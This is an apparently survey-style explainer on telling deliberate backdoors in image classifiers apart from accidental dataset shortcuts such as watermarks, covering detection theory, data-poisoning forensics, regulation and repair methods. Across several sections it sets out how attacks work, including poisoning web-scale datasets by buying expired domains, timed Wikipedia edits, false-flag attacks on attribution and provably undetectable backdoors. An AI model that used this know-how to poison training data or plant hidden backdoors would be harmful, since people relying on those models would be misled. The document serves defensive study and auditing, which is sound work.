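Suppose there is one attack for every 100 accidents. An investigator finds 500 dog photos with an identical red square in the corner, all labelled "lighthouse". If an attack is 10,000 times more likely than an accident to produce this pattern, the odds become 100 to 1 in favour of an attack. If the pattern is instead a stock-photo logo on photos of real lighthouses, an attack and an accident may be about equally likely to produce it, and the odds stay at about 1 to 100. The numbers are invented, but the difference between the two cases is realistic.

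Many published attacks resemble the red squares more than the logo. They use artificial patterns, often with wrong labels, and succeed far more often than the carton writing does. TrojAI's traffic-sign experiment also showed a clear gap between clean and poisoned models for small patches. So a scanner can give useful evidence about common attacks. But an attacker can remove much of this evidence by choosing a trigger that looks accidental, such as a hat.

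*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) treats a trigger as a feature that becomes correlated with a label because an adversary distorted how the data was sampled. Accidental artifacts also come from distorted sampling, for example when a shop's photographs supply much of one class. The cause of the distortion differs, but the resulting correlation may be the same. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) concludes from this overlap that methods against backdoors could help with accidental correlations, and vice versa.

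### Does later theory agree?

Khaddaj and colleagues argued mainly from examples. Pichler and colleagues later proved a related result for detectors that have to work against any attack. They assumed the detector had both the training set and a complete description of the clean distribution, which is much more than any real defender has. They showed that if the number of possible pictures is unlimited, every detector has some combination of clean data and attack for which it can only guess whether the training data is poisoned.

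Suppose there are a million possible pictures, all equally likely in clean data, and an attacker draws the training pictures only from a secret list of 1,000. The two distributions are very different, but every picture on the list could also appear in clean data, so the only clue is that the attacker's pictures repeat more often. In a training set of ten pictures, the chance of any repeat is about 4%, and without a repeat the detector has no evidence of the attack.

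For a finite number of possible pictures |X|, Pichler and colleagues prove that a detector with an error rate of at most α needs at least

N ≥ L/2 + √( L²/4 − (β|X| − 1) · L ), with L = ln(2α)

training pictures, where β describes how much the clean and poisoned distributions may overlap. In the example, β is 0.001, and an error rate of 10% requires at least 40 pictures. For pictures the size of CIFAR-10's, the same β and error rate require more than 10³⁶⁹⁷, compared with the 50,000 that the dataset contains.

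These numbers are so large because they are for a single detector that must handle every possible attack. Pichler and colleagues say that detection can still work in specific cases, and they recommend that defences state what kind of attack they expect. Their proof excludes the case where the clean and poisoned distributions are identical, because detection is then impossible. This would happen if an attacker exactly imitated an accidental shortcut.

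If the watermark on cartons is already common on the web, it belongs to the clean distribution, and a full description of that distribution would give a detector no basis for flagging the watermark as foreign. A scanner with ten clean pictures has much less information about the distribution.

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives conditions under which a defence is possible. In the paper's game, an attacker changes a function so that it gives a different answer on one trigger but agrees with the original on nearly all other inputs. The defender receives either the original function with an ordinary input or the altered function with the trigger, and must decide which pair it was given.

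The trigger must be random, and the attacker must choose the original function before seeing the trigger. Otherwise the attacker could start with a function that already has a backdoor. Suppose each allowed function answers "yes" to one secret input and "no" to all others. The attacker sees that the trigger is input 17, picks an original that answers "yes" to 17, and moves the "yes" to a random input. This removes the exception at 17, so the altered function and its trigger look exactly like an ordinary function and an ordinary input, and the defender can only guess.

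Under their rules, the defender can use the function's answers to ordinary inputs to predict its answer to the suspicious one. A mismatch suggests tampering. For a defender with unlimited computing power, the chance of failure is roughly proportional to

VC dimension × share of inputs that the attacker changed

up to the 50% that comes from guessing. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs for which the allowed functions can produce every possible combination of yes and no answers, so it measures how flexible they are. Defence is easier when the functions are simple and the attacker changes little. With limited computing power, it can be infeasible even where it is possible in principle, assuming that certain cryptographic methods are secure.

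This doesn't contradict Khaddaj and colleagues, since the random trigger is itself an assumption about the attack. The game also doesn't cover accidental artifacts well, because it defines a backdoor as a departure from an original function, and a network that learned the lighthouse logo by accident has no earlier version without the shortcut. Someone could train such a version on pictures without logos, but only if they already suspected the logo.

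Other theoretical work shows that some deliberate backdoors are undetectable even when they don't imitate an accident. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) uses a definition under which no efficient test can tell honestly trained models from backdoored ones, even with access to all their parameters. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) proves a stronger result for one class of networks, whose backdoors can't be detected even with more computing power.

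Their measure is the total variation distance between the distributions of clean and backdoored models, which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. If the distance is 0.02 and half the models have a backdoor, the best possible test is right 51% of the time. In their construction, the distance shrinks as the network's first layer compresses its input more.

The result applies only to networks whose first layer consists of fixed random numbers and whose later layers meet certain mathematical conditions. The backdoor lets its owner change an input substantially while the output stays almost the same, whereas a watermark and the other triggers described so far change the answer. The person who trains the model plants the backdoor by choosing the first layer's random numbers in a special way and leaves the training data untouched, so inspecting the pictures would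 not reveal it.

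## What can an audit of the training data settle?

Data-poisoning attacks and dataset artifacts leave traces in the training pictures, though some other backdoors do not. The pictures and their records can therefore provide evidence that the finished model lacks. Someone who has only a scanner's result needs that evidence, because an alarm is weak evidence of an attack when few models contain a backdoor.

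### How much is an alarm worth?

The earlier EX-RAY example assumed that one downloaded model in 100 had a backdoor. The table uses the same results from Liu and colleagues, for polygon triggers in TrojAI's second round, but assumes a rate of one in 1,000, so that 100 of 100,000 models contain an injected backdoor. Both rates are assumptions.

| Scanner | Backdoored models caught | Clean models flagged | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
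|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ABS | 92% | 39.5% | 92 | about 39,500 | 0.2% |
| ABS with EX-RAY | 72% | 3.4% | 72 | about 3,400 | 2% |

EX-RAY is about 21 times as likely to flag a backdoored model as a clean one. A flag therefore lowers the odds against a backdoor from 999:1 to about 48:1. To reach even odds, the owner would need further evidence that is about 48 times as likely after an attack as without one. A second scanner may not provide it, because TrojAI's detectors sometimes misjudged the same clean models.

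The result depends heavily on the assumed rate of backdoored models. If one model in 20 had a backdoor, slightly more than half of EX-RAY's alarms would be real. A "false" alarm here means only that nobody injected a backdoor, and the model may still have learned a watermark that its owner would want to know about.

### From a trigger to the training pictures

Someone who has the training data can work backwards from a recovered trigger:

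1. Search the training pictures for the pattern.
2. Count how often it appears in each class.
3. Check whether the pictures that contain it have the right labels.
4. Find out where those pictures came from, who supplied them, and whether the files changed later.
5. Retrain the model without them, or estimate what retraining would do.

Searching for identical pixels would often fail, because a recovered trigger only roughly resembles the original. In *Poison Forensics*, Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2021) instead ran Neural Cleanse on poisoned models and flagged every training picture whose internal values in the network were close to those for the recovered trigger. This worked well for artificial triggers, but when the trigger was a pair of eyeglasses in photographs of faces, Neural Cleanse recovered nothing to search for. A person who recognises a watermark can search more directly, for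 instance with software that reads text in pictures.

The count must include both the share of the class that has the mark and the share of marked pictures that belong to the class. For the lighthouse logo, these are 20% and 100%. If another 200 pictures with the logo were spread over the other nine classes, the first share would stay at 20% but the second would fall to 50%. The logo would then be a less reliable sign of a lighthouse, and training on the marked pictures from other classes would lower its weight *w*.

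Even a strong correlation doesn't prove that the model uses the mark. *When a Data Artifact Isn't a Shortcut* (2026) found a real statistical signal in synthetic text data for training reasoning models, but no measurable sign that the models relied on it. It recommends testing such findings with an experiment that changes the suspected cause, which for images can be done by retraining the model on data with the mark changed.

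### Estimating a picture's influence

Retraining without each picture in turn would show how much every picture matters, but *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) notes that this usually takes too much computing power. *Influence functions* estimate the effect from the trained network. *Traceprop* (2026) gives the standard formula:

influence ≈ −(slope of the test picture's loss) · H⁻¹ · (slope of the training picture's loss)

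The slopes measure how each loss changes with the network's parameters, and *H* measures the curvature of the average training loss at the current parameters. A negative result means that the training picture lowers the loss on the test picture, so the training picture supports the answer under investigation.

In the simplified lighthouse network, the calculation needs only the weight *w*. At *w* = 5, the logo raises the dog photograph's probability of being a lighthouse from 1% to 60%. The slope of the loss for the answer "lighthouse" is then −0.4. Suppose each lighthouse photograph with the logo has a slope of −0.1 and the curvature is 0.002. The influence of one such photograph is

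−(−0.4 × −0.1) / 0.002 = −20

The dataset has 10,000 photographs, so removing this one should raise the loss by 20/10,000, or 0.002. The estimated rise for all 200 is 0.4. But a network trained without any logos would have *w* = 0, and the loss would rise from 0.5 to 4.6, about ten times the estimate. Influence functions describe small changes around the trained network, and removing every example of a feature is a large change.

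Shan and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they used influence functions to trace a dirty-label attack on CIFAR-10. Precision (the share of flagged pictures that were poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned pictures that were flagged) were both below 69%. On ImageNet, the calculation had not finished after 15 days on four graphics cards.

### Tracing groups of pictures

Poisoned pictures work as a group, so Shan and colleagues designed a method that searches for groups. It starts with a wrong answer, such as "lighthouse" for a dog photograph with the logo:

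1. For every training picture, calculate how the network's last layer would have to change to give all classes the same probability for that picture.
2. Divide the pictures into two groups, so that those requiring similar changes are together.
3. Make the network forget one group by training it to give equal probabilities for those pictures while keeping its answers for the rest.
4. Check the wrong answer again. If the network is at least as confident in it as before, discard the group as innocent.
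5. Divide the remaining pictures and repeat, until no more groups can go.

In one CIFAR-10 test, the network's average loss on the attacker's chosen label corresponded to a probability of about 91%. Unlearning a clean group of training images raised that probability to 98%, while unlearning a poisoned group lowered it to 0.1%.

The table compares this method with the search based on Neural Cleanse. Each cell gives precision and then recall.

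| Dirty-label attack | Search for recovered trigger | Group method |
|---|---:|---:|
| Yellow square, CIFAR-10 | 98.7% / 96.6% | 99.5% / 98.9% |
| Yellow square, ImageNet | 91.1% / 97.2% | 99.1% / 99.1% |
| Optimised pattern, faces | 94.8% / 97.4% | 99.8% / 99.9% |
| Eyeglasses, faces | 0% / 0% | 99.5% / 97.1% |

Precision was at least 98.4% and recall at least 96.8% on clean-label image attacks. Those attacks altered training pictures, without adding a visible trigger, so that the model would misclassify one particular test picture. The tests therefore didn't cover correctly labelled photographs with a logo, the case that looks most like an accident.

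Shan and colleagues also tested their method on ordinary classification errors and adversarial examples, and it never attributed them to poisoning. A shortcut error is different because a specific group of training pictures causes it. The method would probably trace the dog's misclassification to the photographs with the logo, whoever had put the logo there, but finding out who was responsible for those photographs takes other evidence.

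More recent results show how much the choice of method matters. In *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) gave each class in CIFAR-10 its own 3-by-3-pixel trigger. They put each trigger on 50 training pictures and changed the labels. Each method then ranked the training pictures for a test picture with one of the triggers. The researchers counted how many of the 50 responsible pictures were in each method's top 50.

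| Method | How it ranks pictures | Responsible pictures found |
|---|---|---:|
| Random | By chance | 1.1% |
| TRAK | Fast approximation of influence | 0.9% |
| KronInfluence | Influence functions with an approximate *H* | 5.8% |
| Feature similarity | Similarity of the values passed to the last layer | 98.5% |
| InfoLoss | Uncertainty added by removing a group | 100% |

InfoLoss, their own method, scores a group *S* as

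uncertainty about the answer without S − uncertainty about the answer with S

It measures uncertainty as entropy, using a simplified statistical model of the network. If removing a group doubles the standard deviation of the prediction, the score is ln 2, or about 0.69.

The much simpler similarity method did almost as well. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) found the same pattern in language models, where gradient-based methods did poorly and a method based on internal representations identified nearly all the poisoned examples. These were strong injected triggers, though, and a weak watermark may not dominate a picture's internal representation in the same way. Similarity also doesn't establish a cause, but an auditor could use it to collect suspicious pictures with little computation, then retrain the model without them to see whether the trigger still works.

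All the methods in the CIFAR-10 comparison had to work from a single trained network. The datamodels in the previous section found poisoned pictures better than TRAK and KronInfluence did here, but they needed up to 100,000 networks and were tested differently.

### Auditing the horse tag

The horse tag shows how the whole procedure might work. Lapuschkin and colleagues had already found that adding the tag to a picture could make the classifier answer "horse", so an auditor would know to search for the tag and could start with the lower edges of the training pictures.

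Suppose the training set has about 5,000 pictures, 300 of them show horses, and 60 of those have the tag. If the tag appears nowhere else, every tagged picture shows a horse, compared with 6% of all pictures. Many tagged pictures also show a rider and so belong to the "person" class, but the tag is less useful for recognising people because that class has many other pictures.

The labels are correct, and the tag names its owner. PASCAL VOC's 2007 annotation files also list the Flickr account of a photograph's owner, which the auditor can compare with the tag. The auditor could then look for the same tag on the owner's other photographs, especially ones published before the organisers collected the dataset. Finding it there would show that the tag was an ordinary copyright notice.

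To confirm that the tagged pictures caused the shortcut, the auditor could train three classifiers: one on all the pictures, one without the 60 tagged horse pictures, and one without 60 randomly chosen untagged horse pictures. The third is a control, because removing a fifth of the horse pictures could make the classifier worse at recognizing horses whether or not those pictures had a tag. If adding the tag to pictures without horses makes the first and third classifiers label them as horses, but not the second, the tagged pictures are the cause.

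These results would make an attack very hard to believe. An attacker would have had to supply genuine horse photographs under a real photographer's name, years before anyone noticed the effect, and hope that the organisers selected enough of them.

### What points to an accident or an attack?

Few audits will be this clear. The table lists the kinds of evidence an auditor might find and how each could mislead. The assessments are judgements, not measured error rates.

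| Finding | More likely cause | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| All marked pictures come from one photographer or seller | Accident | An attacker can pose as a seller or take over a seller's website |
| The labels are correct | Accident, but weak evidence | Clean-label attacks keep the labels correct |
| The mark was in use before the dataset existed | Accident | An attacker can copy an existing mark |
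| Marked pictures of many objects have the same wrong label | Attack | A faulty labelling program can repeat an error |
| Someone edited the files after the dataset's release | Attack, but weak evidence | Websites often resize or re-encode pictures |
| Many new accounts uploaded marked pictures together | Attack | A museum or company may have moved its archive |
| The marks are identical down to the pixel | Attack, in some cases | Watermarking software also makes identical copies |

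The last finding is more useful if the auditor knows when the pictures were resized. Suppose an agency stamps its logo on photographs of many sizes, and the dataset's creators later shrink them all to 224 by 224 pixels. The logos will differ in size and sharpness. If they are identical in the finished dataset, someone or some program probably added them after the shrinking. That still might not be an attack, since the blue bands on the aeroplane pictures also came from processing.

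Several findings together can be much stronger evidence of tampering than one. A single wrong label may be a mistake, but it would be hard to find an innocent explanation for 500 wrong labels on pictures that have the same new mark and were all uploaded in one week by accounts with no other activity. The auditor still shouldn't treat these findings as completely independent, because one faulty import could have caused both the wrong labels and the unusual upload dates.

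Correct labels can't settle the question in the other direction, as the cats in hats from Khaddaj and colleagues showed.

An attacker might also try to frame an innocent supplier by preparing a misclassification that leads the tracing method to that supplier, which Shan and colleagues call a "false flag" attack. They recommend that a person review the result and compare it with reliable records before anyone takes lasting action. *On the Fragility of Data Attribution When Learning Is Distributed* (2026) notes that attribution research rarely considers participants who deliberately manipulate the scores, so high accuracy in ordinary tests doesn't rule out a false flag attack.

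### Pictures that change after collection

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the pictures separately. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* that an attacker could buy a website's domain name after its owner stops paying for it, then put new pictures at the old addresses. They estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 pictures.

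The attacker can't change the captions in the published list, but can change the images. If an expired website hosted lighthouse photographs, its new owner could serve the same photographs with a logo added. The captions would still be correct, so an auditor who checked only the labels would find nothing wrong.

To test the effect of such control, Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 pictures, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a CLIP model on the result. They replaced only pictures hosted on domains that were for sale. The attack made the model assign a particular picture to the chosen class 60% of the time. Because the attack targeted individual pictures and didn't use a trigger that works on any picture, the result shows that small changes can matter but not that 1,000 logos would create a backdoor.

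They also looked for real attacks by searching for domains that had changed owners since the dataset's release and now returned different pictures. For Conceptual Captions 3M, they had the original pictures to compare against. A check for visible changes found one such domain, whose new owner was returning advertisements. A stricter check, which detects any change to a file, found two more, but those domains had only lapsed for a while and their original owners had re-encoded the pictures. In LAION-400M, they found no domain with these signs of an attack, but this evidence is weaker because they lacked the original files and checked only a sample of the domains by hand.

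Changes to files are too common to be good evidence of an attack by themselves. Of the 3.3 million pictures in Conceptual Captions 3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and 1.8 million of those had changed. So if 60% of the pictures with a suspicious mark have changed, that is about the normal rate. A change of ownership followed by the same mark appearing on pictures of one class would be much more informative.

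Timing can also matter for datasets built from Wikipedia, because its official copies follow a predictable schedule. An attacker can edit a page shortly before the copying program reaches it, and the copy keeps the change even if an editor reverses it within minutes. The page's edit history would show the auditor when the change appeared and disappeared.

Carlini and colleagues recommend publishing a *cryptographic hash* for each picture. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and even a tiny change to the file produces a different code. Someone who downloads the picture later can recompute the code and reject the file if it doesn't match. Six of the datasets they studied adopted such hashes. However, users also lose pictures that were harmlessly re-encoded, which in Conceptual Captions 3M would have been more than half of those still online.

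A hash check also can't detect anything that was already in the original picture. If sellers had written on their carton photographs before the dataset's creators collected them, every file would still pass. Hashes can therefore help rule out later tampering, but they can't show that a dataset is free of shortcuts.

### When the data or the records are missing

Many people who receive a model can't do this audit because they never receive its training data. Reese and colleagues say that TrojAI concentrated on inspecting finished models for this reason. Knowing the dataset's name may not be enough, because if the dataset is a list of web addresses, an auditor who downloads it two years later will get a different set of pictures from the one that trained the model. Shan and colleagues' method needs the actual training set, the training procedure and the exact picture that the model misclassified.

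Even a developer with all the data may have trouble connecting a suspicious picture to its supplier. *Traceprop* says that existing tools either estimate a training example's influence on the model or keep records of a file's history, but don't link the two. An identifier that stays with each picture from collection to training would let the auditor match influence estimates to those records. Without it, a developer might find the 60 pictures that caused a shortcut but not know which of ten suppliers sent them.

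The design of *federated learning* partly provides the link to the supplier, because each participant trains on its own data and sends only model updates to a central server. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that traces a misclassification to the participants who caused it. But the server can't see their pictures, so an investigator can't tell from the updates alone whether a participant planted a mark or unknowingly trained on photographs from a single agency.

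### Would current rules catch an accidental artifact?

The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring an audit of this kind, but only for systems it classes as high-risk, which include many medical devices. Article 10 requires developers of these systems to manage and examine their training data, including its origin, how they collected and labelled it, and biases likely to affect health, safety or fundamental rights. A metal token that leads a model to misdiagnose pneumonia would fall within the purpose of this rule. But the article doesn't require a specific test, such as pasting the token onto other scans, so a developer could examine the data in good faith and miss the shortcut. Article 15 separately requires measures against data poisoning where appropriate.

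These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2027 for products such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying them to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest, respectively, so developers need to check which dates are in force.

The Act also requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs. These logs record how a system operates, so they could help an investigator find the misclassification that started an inquiry, but they don't show where the training images came from.

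Since August 2025, developers of new general-purpose models have had to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template asks for the main datasets and the web domains that supplied the most material. A summary might show that a shopping site supplied many pictures, but not that the cartons in those pictures have writing on them. A model that only sorts pictures into fixed classes would not normally count as general-purpose, so the requirement would not normally apply to it.

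American guidance focuses more on attackers. NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning, published in March 2025, is voluntary and classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. It covers backdoor poisoning and defences such as cleaning the training data and reconstructing triggers. A watermark that enters a dataset by accident isn't an attack in this scheme. Someone who later adds the watermark to a picture to fool the model is carrying out an evasion attack, but by then the model has learned the shortcut.

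In May 2025, the US cybersecurity agency CISA published joint guidance on AI data security with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It recommends tracking where data came from, protecting files with hashes and digital signatures, and checking for poisoned data. It also discusses statistical bias, not only deliberate attacks. A developer who followed it could trace a suspicious mark much more easily. To find the mark, someone would still have to look for features that correlate with one label, because an authentic file from a known supplier can contain a watermark.

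Reese and colleagues likewise recommend sourcing data carefully and checking where a model came from, combined with filtering and monitoring while the model is in use. They consider it impractical for any one organisation to fully check the public datasets and outside models it relies on.

In July 2026, Mandal and colleagues proposed broadening dataset audits to treat misleading correlations as a possible route for attacks as well as a source of bias. Auditors following this proposal could list the marks and backgrounds that go with each class, add them to pictures of other classes, and publish the attack success rates with the dataset. The list would include the lighthouse logo even if nobody could establish who had put it on the photographs.

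## Can a shortcut be removed once it is found?

After an audit identifies the lighthouse logo as a shortcut, the network still responds to it. The model's owner doesn't need to know who put the logo on the photographs to repair the network, because the same training files produce the same network no matter who added it.

The most direct repair is to delete the 200 marked photographs and train again. This removes a fifth of the lighthouse photographs, and the owner first has to find every marked one. Anders and colleagues used CIFAR-10 to test a search method called spectral signatures. It takes the network's internal features for all pictures with one label, finds the direction in which they vary most, and flags the pictures furthest out in that direction. They put a small grey square on 10% of the training pictures and relabelled them "airplane". The method separated these from the real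 airplanes perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.0. When they instead put the square on a quarter of the real airplanes and left the labels alone, the AUROC was about 0.5, no better than guessing.

The method probably detected objects that didn't match their labels rather than the square. If so, it would work no better against a clean-label attack than against an accidental shortcut.

### Adding the mark to every class

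The owner can also keep the marked photographs and make the logo uninformative. Suppose the owner stamps it on a fifth of the photographs in the other nine classes, 1,800 in all, and continues training. At *w* = 5, the classifier assigns a dog photograph with the logo a 60% probability of being a lighthouse, so the photograph's loss has a slope of +0.6 with respect to *w*. If the other stamped photographs are similar, their slopes add up to +1,080. The 200 marked lighthouses have slopes of −0.1 each, which add up to only −20. Gradient descent therefore lowers *w* until the logo has little influence.

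*Class Artifact Compensation*, the repair method that Anders and colleagues developed, builds on this idea:

1. Group the heatmaps with SpRAy, and have a person identify which pictures contain the artifact.
2. Build a model of the artifact. A watermark can be cut out and pasted onto other pictures with the trigger formula from the first section. A mannequin's head looks different in every picture, so the researchers describe it as a direction in the network's internal features. They train a linear classifier to separate pictures with the artifact from pictures without it, and use the classifier's weights as the direction *v*, scaled to length 1.
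3. Either add the artifact to pictures of all classes and continue training, or insert a step into the network that removes it.

For an artifact described as a direction, both versions of the third step use the same formula:

a′ = a + (v · z − v · a) · v

where *a* is the picture's list of internal features. This sets the amount of *v* in the picture to the amount in *z* and leaves everything at right angles to *v* alone. To add the artifact, *z* is the average for pictures that have it. To remove it, *z* is the average for pictures of the same class that don't.

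In the five-feature network from the section on EX-RAY, a dog with the logo had a total of 2 and was classified as "lighthouse". If *v* contains only the logo feature, removing it lowers the total to −3 and changes the classification to "dog".

The result depends on finding the right direction. Suppose the lighthouses with the logo also have taller towers, so that *v* has a tower component of 0.6 and a logo component of 0.8. An unmarked lighthouse has a tower value of 4, so *v · z* is 2.4. The correction then adds 1.44 to the tower feature and 1.92 to the logo feature of a dog without the logo. The dog's total rises from −3 to 0.36, so the repaired network classifies it as a lighthouse.

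### Results on ImageNet and skin images

The coloured digits are the clearest test of continued training, because the researchers added the colour to the test pictures. Colouring every test digit had badly misled some of the original networks. After further training with that colour added to a fifth of the images in every class, all the networks classified coloured digits nearly as accurately as ordinary ones, at about 99%. Continued training can therefore remove even strong accidental triggers.

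Anders and colleagues continued training a VGG16 network on 100 ImageNet classes with artifacts added, and compared it with a copy that had the same extra training without them. The repair clearly helped against the carton writing and against a jigsaw pattern that covers many pictures in the "jigsaw puzzle" class. With the pattern on every test picture, the unrepaired copy's accuracy collapsed, while the repaired network reached about 50%. The repair had little or no benefit for small marks such as the Alibaba watermark, probably because the network had hardly used them. Accuracy on ordinary pictures did not visibly fall.

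The version that removes the direction needs no further training. The researchers tested it on ISIC 2019, a collection of skin photographs in which colourful band-aids appear only next to ordinary moles. A network that learns this shortcut could mistake a melanoma beside a band-aid for a harmless mole. Adding the band-aid direction to the features at a late layer lowered the average probability of the correct diagnosis from 97% to 11% and raised that of "ordinary mole" from 51% to 94%. Removing the direction brought both almost back to their original values.

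This evidence is weaker than it looks because the test removes the same direction it added. Anders and colleagues recognise the problem and use heatmaps to check that the direction represents the band-aid. But Clark and colleagues found that heatmaps tend to highlight anything that stands out, so they could highlight a colourful band-aid even if the direction doesn't represent it. A better test would be to paste band-aids next to melanomas and count how many diagnoses change.

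In a dataset of faces, the direction for shirt collars, which the network associated with men, also seemed to capture uncovered ears. The correction fixed a larger share of the network's wrong answers than the share of right answers it made wrong. But overall accuracy still fell, because the network had been right 94% of the time and so had far more right answers to lose.

### Why fixing one shortcut can strengthen another

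Once the logo has raised the probability for a foggy lighthouse photograph to 97%, the slope for any other helpful cue in it, such as blue sea, is only 0.03 in size. If the owner removes the logo's influence, the size rises to 0.40, and training pushes the classifier about 13 times as hard towards using the sea.

Li and colleagues built the UrbanCars dataset to measure this effect. Each picture shows a car on a background with another object beside it, and the network has to decide whether the car is an "urban" type, such as a hatchback, or a "country" type, such as a truck. In training, 95% of the cars have a matching background, such as an alley for a hatchback, and 95% have a matching object, such as a fire hydrant. The two matches are independent, so only 0.25% of the cars have neither.

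The table shows a ResNet-50's accuracy on a mix of pictures like the training set, and how many percentage points it loses when one or both cues are misleading. A minus sign means accuracy rose. CutMix, a common training technique, pastes part of one picture into another. The next three rows use a single repair method, which needs labels for the cues it should ignore.

| Training | Usual accuracy (%) | Loss, misleading background | Loss, misleading object | Loss, both |
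|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Standard | 97.6 | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| CutMix | 96.6 | 45.0 | 4.8 | 86.5 |
| Background labels only | 94.7 | −2.2 | 27.0 | 25.2 |
| Object labels only | 94.2 | 36.1 | −2.8 | 35.8 |
| Both kinds of label | 89.0 | 2.2 | 1.0 | −0.4 |
| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7 | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Labelling only the backgrounds removed the background shortcut but more than doubled the accuracy loss from a misleading object. Li and colleagues compare this to the arcade game Whac-A-Mole. The partial repair still helped on the hardest pictures, where the accuracy loss fell from about 69 points to 25.

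The evidence from ImageNet is weaker. When the researchers retrained only the last layer of a ResNet-50, adding a watermark to the carton pictures raised carton accuracy by 30 points. This gain grew to 36 points after training on pictures with altered textures, which was meant to reduce reliance on texture, and also after training on pictures with altered backgrounds. The six-point difference amounts to only three of the 50 carton pictures.

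### Last Layer Ensemble

*Last Layer Ensemble* is Li and colleagues' own solution. They suspected that a single classifier can't easily learn to ignore every cue at once, because altering one cue may make another stand out more. They therefore trained several last layers on the same internal features. One sees the original pictures, and each of the others sees pictures with one kind of change, such as an added watermark or a different background. A further classifier estimates which kind of change a new picture has, and the network combines the scores accordingly:

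score of class c = Σ_d P(d | picture) · s_c,d

where *d* is a kind of change and *s_c,d* is the score from the last layer trained on it.

On ImageNet, the carton gain fell from 30 points to 10, and the loss in overall accuracy from the watermark fell from 25.4 points to 6.2. The network also relied less on texture and backgrounds, while its accuracy on ordinary pictures barely changed, from 76.4% to 76.3%. The combination mattered, because a single last layer trained on all the changes still had a carton gain of 18 points, and simply averaging the separate layers gave a gain of 36.

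The method doesn't need labels for individual pictures, but someone has to name the shortcuts in advance and know how to alter them, so it would not help with a watermark that nobody had noticed. Li and colleagues also tested several methods designed to infer the shortcuts automatically, and these still strengthened some shortcuts while weakening others. On UrbanCars, the network learned the background shortcut first and the object shortcut later, so the shortcut such a method detected depended on the stage of training at which it was applied.

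### Leaving out the features that detect writing

An easier option for a developer who reuses an ImageNet network is to leave out the features that respond most to writing before training the new last layer. In the Caltech-256 experiment by Bykov and colleagues, leaving out 0.5% of the features was enough to help, and leaving out up to 10% did not significantly reduce accuracy.

This works because the new last layer has no weight for a feature it never receives, so the feature can't change any class's score. Removing features could reduce performance more on a task that involves reading, such as recognising brands of packaged food. Bykov and colleagues also chose the features using only Chinese characters, so a developer worried about hospital tokens or coloured borders would have to repeat the selection with those marks.

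### Are injected triggers easier to remove?

Liu and colleagues, who developed EX-RAY, compared the two kinds of repair on five clean and five poisoned CIFAR-10 models. They used *unlearning*, in which they stamped a recovered trigger on pictures of the source class, kept the correct labels and continued training. They gave all ten models the same amount of repair, then searched for triggers again, assuming that a model is harder to exploit if an attack on it requires a larger trigger.

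The average size of the injected triggers grew from 19 to 97, while accuracy fell by 1.0 point. The average size of the natural triggers grew only from 25.8 to 60.2, and accuracy fell by 2.8 points. In one clean model, the natural trigger that made the model classify cats as dogs grew from 24 to 59 but was still one of the smallest triggers between any two classes.

Their explanation is that an injected trigger is not part of the ordinary data, so correctly labelled examples can cancel its effect without changing much else in the model. A natural trigger, however, may reflect a real similarity between cats and dogs, in which case a model that ignored it would lose useful evidence.

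The experiment is small, and Liu and colleagues describe its findings as initial insights. It also doesn't test watermarks. A watermark is a natural trigger, but it isn't part of the object, so it may be as easy to unlearn as an injected one. The results on coloured digits support this. How hard a trigger is to unlearn probably depends more on whether it is part of the object than on whether someone planted it.

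### What can remain after a repair

"Easier to remove" doesn't mean that the backdoor is gone. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, because weaknesses may remain after a repair and defenders can't be certain that a model is clean. TrojAI scored repairs by their *fidelity*:

fidelity = (S_before − S_after) / S_before × A_after / A_before

where *S* is the attack success rate and *A* is accuracy on clean pictures. If a repair lowers the success rate from 100% to 20% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. In one image test, removing weights from the network achieved 0.52. The best method in that comparison, which corrects the network's internal values for suspicious pictures, achieved 0.97. It had learned how to do this from other models with known triggers, so a new kind of trigger could be harder for it.

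For clean models, TrojAI set the first factor to 1, so only accuracy counted. A repair would earn no points for removing an accidental watermark shortcut. If the test pictures also had the watermark, removing the shortcut could lower the score, because the shortcut had been improving accuracy.

Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, argue that a repair can stop the known trigger from working while other patterns still activate the same backdoor. They measured how the original trigger changes the network's internal features on average. Then, for each test picture, they searched for a small change to the pixels that raised the target class's score and moved the features in the same direction.

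The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10 after each of two repairs. BAN, which also appeared among the trigger inversion methods, trains the network further while disturbing its neurons. NAD trains the network to imitate a clean network's internal responses. Random guessing among the ten classes would give an attack success rate of about 10%.

| Original trigger | Original, after BAN (%) | Alternatives, after BAN (%) | Original, after NAD (%) | Alternatives, after NAD (%) |
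|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| White square | 11.7 | 80.9 | 8.9 | 63.4 |
| Slight warping | 8.6 | 82.0 | 10.4 | 68.1 |
| Blended-in image | 9.4 | 87.5 | 7.9 | 79.1 |
| Pattern that varies with the picture | 21.1 | 74.2 | 10.4 | 85.0 |

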